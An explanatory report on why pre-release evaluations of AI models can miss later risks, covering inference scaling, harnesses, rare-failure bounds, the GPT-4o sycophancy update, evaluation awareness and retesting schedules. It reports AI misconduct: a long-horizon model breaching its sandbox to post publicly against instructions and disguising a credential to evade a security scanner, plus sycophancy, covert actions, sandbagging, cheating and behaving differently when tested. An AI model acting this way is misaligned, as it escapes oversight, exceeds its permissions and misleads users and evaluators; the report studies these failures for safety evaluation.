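METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but recent models can make use of far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests the institute ran with Irregular, another evaluator of models' cyber abilities. To keep tests affordable, evaluators usually limit how long an agent can run. Older models gained little from extra time because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Leading models released since November 2025 made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

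Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker could easily afford one.

Time horizons also grow with the token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete in 80 per cent of attempts rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens a model needs for it. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one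 simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI has since given models 100 million in such simulations and expects still more to help.

As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to pay for runs that use many of them. A hosted model can therefore become more dangerous after release merely because its price falls.

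More computing helps with some kinds of work more than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using the same simple scaffold and much larger compute budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
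| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for them. On separate cyber tasks, all ten models AISI had tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since a scaffold designed for a particular task might achieve more.

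The way a model uses its token budget also affects its success rate. In one study, dividing the same number of tokens among ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, so a user could match these rates only with a way to recognise the right answer. Feedback also helps within a single long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it was not.

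Extra computing may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares offensive security tasks with defensive ones, in which an agent investigates an attack. Higher spending raised success on the offensive tasks because agents could explore for longer and had more chances to recover from errors. On the defensive tasks, it often led to more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue. This is one study of two benchmarks, but AISI also finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work.

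### The same model with different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Software called a harness, much like a scaffold, connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, in results published on the same day in September 2026.

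ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long conversations into summaries. The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap is about as wide at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent.

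On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with OpenAI's features, so a bigger budget does not explain the difference. The two measurements show how much a released model could gain if someone replaced poor software around it with better software. They do not show that Astra improved after release, because both are of the same model at one time.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was on the market. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two features switched on. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest moves as well. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and sells the service it recommends,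 but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, already used both settings, so the higher score reflected an ability that customers had all along and that the original test had missed. The consequence for a safety decision is much the same as if the model had improved, because a developer that approved a model based on the lower score would have underestimated it.

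### Gains on one model and progress between models

People easily confuse gains like these with progress from one model to the next. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, a gain of 55 points between models. Changing the harness at maximum effort added 36 points on Astra alone.

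Newer models often gain more from the same enhancement, so evaluators cannot always separate the effect of the enhancement from that of a better model by subtraction. AISI found that the growth of cyber time horizons over the past year looked about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A low token limit can therefore understate both what each model can do and how much models have improved.

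McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. The newer models did not always need fewer tokens and generally gained less from many short attempts than older models did. A safety margin based on how much an enhancement helped last year's model may therefore be too small or too large for this year's.

### Whether a safety margin is enough

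A developer might argue that it does not need to retest a model after release if the first tests used the best tools, scaffolds and budgets available, and the threshold for release left room for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues recommend both precautions. As an example of a cautious threshold, they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts, and reached a danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

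Testing a model once before release can be enough when the developer controls how people use it. Outsiders can change little beyond the prompt if the model is a hosted chatbot with no API, no tools and a small token budget. The case for one-time testing is also strong when a model is far below the danger level and its score has stopped rising with extra computing. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget testers need to be confident that a score has stopped rising. METR's experiment offers some support, since a margin of 20 points would have covered everything its engineers managed to add to GPT-4. If the developer retires a model after a few months, people also have less time to invent new ways of improving it.

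The coding model meets few of these conditions. It scored 10 per cent in March, 30 points below the danger level, and the browser raised its score by 20 points. A further rise of 10 points, much less than the 25 points in AISI's example, would bring it to the danger level. Thorough testers could have tried a browser in March, because browsers already existed, but not a scaffold that someone would write in August with the help of a model that did not yet exist.

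Newer models can already improve older or smaller ones by writing scaffolds for them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On one platform, a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17, while those by stronger models raised it by 0.31. The strongest scaffolds partly exploited regularities in the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on real work. Even so, a model's capability depends partly on later models, which its developer cannot include in a test before release.

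Nobody knows how large a margin would cover such improvements. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each added enhancement brings less than the one before, but lacked the data to say how much several could achieve together. Developers' policies can also be vague about the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy at 25 per cent for its treatment of post-training enhancements, because the company says that it takes the uncertainty into account but does not say how large a buffer it allows. Without a number, nobody can tell when later gains have used up the margin. A very wide margin would be safer, but the coding model's danger level is 40 per cent, so a margin of 40 points would rule out every model that completed even one attack.

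Davidson and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model may need a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and stops risky enhancements. Evidence gathered after release can then partly replace a wide margin. The developer of an open model cannot do this, so the margin it sets before release has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as copies remain in use. Eli and Joel argue that any risk assessment for open or stolen weights should take later enhancements into account.

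## Failures that appear only in use

A released model can also fail without becoming more capable. It can pass testing and then fail in use because the failure is rare, people use the model differently from the testers, the model detects the test and behaves differently, or the system changes after testing.

### Rare failures

Suppose that testers want to know whether the coding model ever deletes a customer's files without permission. They run n independent trials, and it never does. If the true chance of a failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

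(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Testers would need 300 million trials without a failure to lower that maximum to one a day.

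The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero. If it is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand trials would have a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures, but 100 million uses a day would produce about 1,000. A developer might accept that many failures if they were clumsy answers, but not if each one lost a customer's files.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and if the graders notice every failure. Testers often produce many trials by rewording a few scenarios. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, a thousand versions provide little more evidence than one.

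### Forecasting from a small sample

Counting failures misses differences in how likely each prompt is to cause one. One prompt might get dangerous instructions out of a model once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion, but testers who try each prompt once will probably see two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to forecast failures too rare to show up in a test.

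A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. It takes less computation to pick one harmful answer and calculate its likelihood from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow with n in a regular way:

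−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

They estimated the constants C and k from the ten worst prompts in a test and then extended the curve to larger n. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in n reduces −ln Q by a quarter. Two more such steps bring it to 3.9 at n = 100,000, or a Q of about 2 per cent. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about once in 50 attempts, although the worst prompt in the test succeeded only about once in 1,000.

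To check the method, the researchers had a model write prompts asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts for the worst prompt came that close. Forecasts that are too low give the developer false confidence, and the method produced them 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

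The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular product, and forecast how likely the worst one was to make the model choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the model was answering artificial multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

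The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's refusals or customers find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of queries. Their method can help a developer that tests for the right failure with too few prompts, but not one that tests for the wrong failure.

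### An update that passed its checks

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to make the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and this behaviour was not rare. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

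The new version generally did well on the fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and launched it.

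OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to make it sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and rewarding the model for these ratings weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial with users also relied on ratings and preferences, so it probably shared the weakness of the training and was likely to favour a model that flattered people.

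More tests of the same kind would not have caught the problem, because none of them measured the relevant behaviour. After two days of real use, by Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI says that people had also come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that different groups use the same model for very different work. Teachers planning lessons and programmers fixing software may both be satisfied with a model that harms someone in distress, and an average over all its tasks can hide the harm.

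The case also supports better testing before release. The experts noticed something before launch, and a test for sycophancy might have confirmed it. OpenAI has since added such tests and says behaviour problems can now block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

### Longer runs than the tests covered

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a different gap between tests and use. It appeared in a model designed to work alone for very long periods, when the company began using it internally with limited access and monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they worked, but the new model often kept trying.

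In one case, OpenAI had a model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The competing model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own.

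In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a long series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. Failures are also more likely in longer runs. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an unwanted action in any given hour, a one-hour test will almost never show one, but a 100-hour run has an almost 10 per cent chance of including at least one.

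OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

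That evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI gives no failure rates, and a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. In one incident that OpenAI rated as low-severity, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. Still, the company found the problems while few people had access to the model. If it had released the model to the public right after its standard tests, customers would have encountered them first.

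### How well models recognise tests

A test of whether a model would resort to blackmail needs an invented company, emails and secret, and the model may notice that they are invented. Anthropic withheld the full results of one such set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that it was being tested. All the tests were variants of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many others without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

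The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether a record comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The paper reports the result as an AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

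These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The scores also partly reflect style. Which model had written a real conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation, when ideally it should have made no difference.

Researchers can search the reasoning that models write during a test for unprompted remarks about being tested. The rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, according to the system card that Li and colleagues cite. Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

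Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore also uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the company's figures for its automated behaviour audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. Anthropic's report does not estimate whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and cheema argues that readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

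### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness matters mainly when it changes how models behave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to take "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the training also made the models more explicit about being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about tests from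 the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Anthropic has changed its models' internal activity to suppress their awareness of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and little effect on other tests, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Cooperation may have increased because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, or because suspecting that a request is a trick is part of how it recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests.

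A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark. When the sentence was added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

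Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent between the two settings in how readily they complied with requests. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had only a limited effect on their behaviour.

In an OpenAI study reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test runs and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases.

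The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

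A model that recognizes it is being tested can look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the effect varies widely between models and tests. This is a bigger problem for estimating how often a model will fail than for comparing two models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help rank them. But OpenAI could not have estimated the rate of failures in Codex from the test score.

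Test awareness also weakens the bound of 3/n. Suppose the coding model recognises 8,000 of its 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,000 trials are evidence about real use, so the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, a clean result sets no bound on the failure rate in real use.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which warns that a misaligned model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or avoid closer monitoring. The report also says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect.

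Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, writes in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models.

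### Systems that learn while in use

Most tests rely on a sequence that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. A developer stops changing the weights, evaluators test them, and customers then use the same weights until the next update. Each update can introduce new faults. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Although they all had the same name, each was a distinct version, so OpenAI could test a new one before launch and go back to an old one afterwards.

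With continual learning, a model would keep adjusting its weights as people used it. If the coding model worked this way, it would change a little each time a customer accepted or rejected its code. By June its weights would differ from those the testers had examined in March, even though nobody had released an update.

The initiative describes how a coding model that keeps learning after release could become less safe without any attack. Suppose the model refuses to write a program that breaks into a computer, and the customer replies that she is a security professional who needs the program for her work. Many customers who say this are telling the truth. If the model learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually learn to give in even when the claim is false. Learning new skills could also overwrite some of its training to refuse, because the same weights hold both.

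The GPT-4o case makes this more plausible, since a reward based on users' approval seems to have weakened a restraint there too. But OpenAI applied that reward in a separate round of training before launch. Under continual learning, the shift might be too gradual for anyone to tell when the model went wrong, and there might be no obvious earlier version to restore.

In an article published in January 2026, the initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and the article's author thought it was still fairly far off. Conversations with users do not directly change the weights of today's models. Developers may collect feedback from these conversations, but they use it to train a separate new version, which they can test before release.

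Many products have a memory, which stores facts about a user and gives them to the model in later conversations. Memory does not change the model's weights, and a developer can delete a harmful entry much more easily than it can remove something the model has learned. Still, OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore miss problems that appear after a user has talked to the product for months.

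If continual learning arrives, testing more often will not be enough. A model that learned from every interaction would also learn from its tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it, but the result would describe the model only as it was when they copied it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several other measures. Developers could keep logs of what a model learns, or build it so that the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while others adapt. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation if it drifts further. Interpretability tools might eventually check after each change whether the mechanism that makes a model refuse is still intact. None of these measures is fully developed, and current interpretability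 methods assume that the weights do not change.

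## When to test again and how to compare results

Evaluators have to decide when to retest a released model and how to judge whether the new result really differs from the old one.

### Four triggers for a new test

A developer can tie re-evaluation to elapsed time, added compute, a change to the system or an event outside the company. Each trigger would catch only some of what happens to the coding model in its first year.

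| Trigger | When it leads to a test of the coding model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | In September, six months after release | The browser in May and the new checkpoint in July, until September |
| Added compute | When further training has used a set amount of computing | The browser, which needed no training |
| A change to the system | In May and July | A scaffold that an outsider publishes in August |
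| An outside event | In August, when the scaffold appears | Improvements that attackers keep secret |

Retesting on a fixed date covers changes nobody noticed, and outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to it. Retesting after a set amount of additional training compute follows the developer's own training more closely, including long rounds of fine-tuning under an unchanged product name. But it misses improvements that take little compute, such as a short round of fine-tuning.

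*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) considers products that contain a language model, such as software for clinical research. The product's answers can change when the supplier releases a new version of the model, the product's makers rewrite its prompts, or someone updates the documents that the model looks up, even if the rest of the code stays the same. Zhou therefore recommends regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of questions to check that what used to work still does.

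Events outside a company can be a reason to test again, such as an incident at another company, a published way around a model's safeguards, or a fall in the price of computing. A developer can respond only if it watches for such events, and few developers have promised to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies' policies in December 2025, and 10 companies scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the company. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent. Meta scored 25 per cent for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

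According to the Frontier Model Forum, the right timing also depends partly on the danger of the capability, planned increases in model size and how easily the developer can reverse a deployment. Developers may also run unscheduled tests to check an assumption, for example that the lack of a certain laboratory skill is what holds attackers back.

### What developers promise

The December 2025 ratings also cover how precisely each policy commits the company to testing at a set frequency. Anthropic scored 100 per cent because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of added compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for better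 fine-tuning and tools. These scores are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned the top score. Its original policy of September 2023 set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It said the extra time had improved the elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The choice of interval matters much more than a three-day delay, because rushed tests are more likely to miss an ability and a longer interval gives a model more time to gain one unnoticed.

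Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones it believes could pose significant additional risks. This is a developer-level assessment, which periodically reviews a company's models and safeguards together. An older model is therefore reviewed again even if its developer has not changed it.

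A new report does not necessarily include new tests of every model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lack of detail lets its evaluators drop tests that have become too easy, but makes successive reports harder to compare. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists policy changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

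Anthropic also publishes updates between reports. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must explain how a new model changes its risk analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than those covered in the last report. Someone has to decide what counts as significant, which requires the kind of comparison that evaluators find difficult.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on the pace of progress, which nobody can measure by testing one model once. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In its example, effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it ordinarily would in two. The baseline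 is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, so the company needs comparable measurements over a long period.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a report dated the day before, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner argues that the two statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Scheduled tests of released models alone could have missed the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that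 the change had come earlier, with the models of mid-July already past the company's early-warning threshold.

### How long a developer can wait

A developer can estimate a suitable interval from how fast capability is growing and how much room is left before it becomes dangerous. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and can grow by a factor of m before it reaches the danger level. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), so it reaches the danger level when

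2^(t/D) = m

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives t = D·log2(m). If testing and responding to the result take L months, the next test must start within

T = D·log2(m) − L

With a doubling time of 4 months, a fourfold margin (two doublings) and 2 months for testing and response, T is 4 × 2 − 2, or 6 months. Small changes in these assumptions can change T a lot.

| Doubling time D (months) | Margin m | Testing and response L (months) | Latest start T (months) |
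|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer has to start the next test immediately. If T were negative, the developer could not finish the test in time even by starting immediately.

The formula needs a measure of capability that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. A success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, so the coding model's developer would have to convert its danger level of 8 attacks in 20 into another measure before using the formula.

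The margin is also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper end of its confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times its best estimate. If the danger level is four times the best estimate, it is only about 1.7 times the upper end, and a developer that wanted to allow for this would have to start the next test in about five weeks instead of six months. Anthropic had a related problem with its first policy, which required a sixfold buffer. It acknowledged in 2024 that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

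A value for D taken from published doubling times can go out of date, because the pace of progress can change. According to METR (2026), time horizons grew roughly sixfold in the nine months before January 2026, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If D fell from 4 months to 2, a developer that had planned to wait 6 months should have started testing after 2.

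The more serious difficulty is that these doubling times describe a trend across successive leading models, each able to do longer tasks than the one before. They do not show how fast any single model improves after release. A model's abilities jump when someone adds a tool or a better scaffold, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such jumps happen or how large they are.

The formula is therefore more useful for deciding how often a developer should assess its whole line of models, including unreleased ones. For one released model, a fixed date works best as a backstop. The developer should test before it adds the browser, even if no scheduled test is due.

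### What breaks a comparison

Suppose the coding model completes 2 of 20 attacks in March and 6 in September. Evaluators have to check whether the test has changed before concluding that the model has improved.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance on automated tests. It advises evaluators to always score answers with the same criteria and graders. To compare models under equal conditions, evaluators should also keep prompts and settings the same. To find the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the prompts to each model.

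Evaluators who test a model repeatedly usually need to know both whether the model itself has changed and what an attacker could do with it. In September, they could answer the first question by running the coding model with the scaffold from March, and get a better idea of the second by running it with the best software then available. If they ran only the second test, they could not tell whether a higher score came from the model or the software. They also need to count refusals separately from failures.

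The grader can change too. Many automated tests use a language model to mark the answers, and if the supplier updates that model, the same answer may get a different mark. The International Network recommends checking automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators can also have the new grader re-mark some old answers to see whether the marks change.

#### Leaked and faulty tasks

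If test questions are in a model's training data, the model may do better on them than on similar new ones. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and in March it described checking whether the public ones had distorted its results (METR, 2026). Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The figures for other models mostly changed by only 5 to 10 per cent.

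The drop does not prove that the tasks leaked, though it looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Almost all of the difference came from five public AI research tasks, and Opus 4.6 generally does well at that kind of work. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the score.

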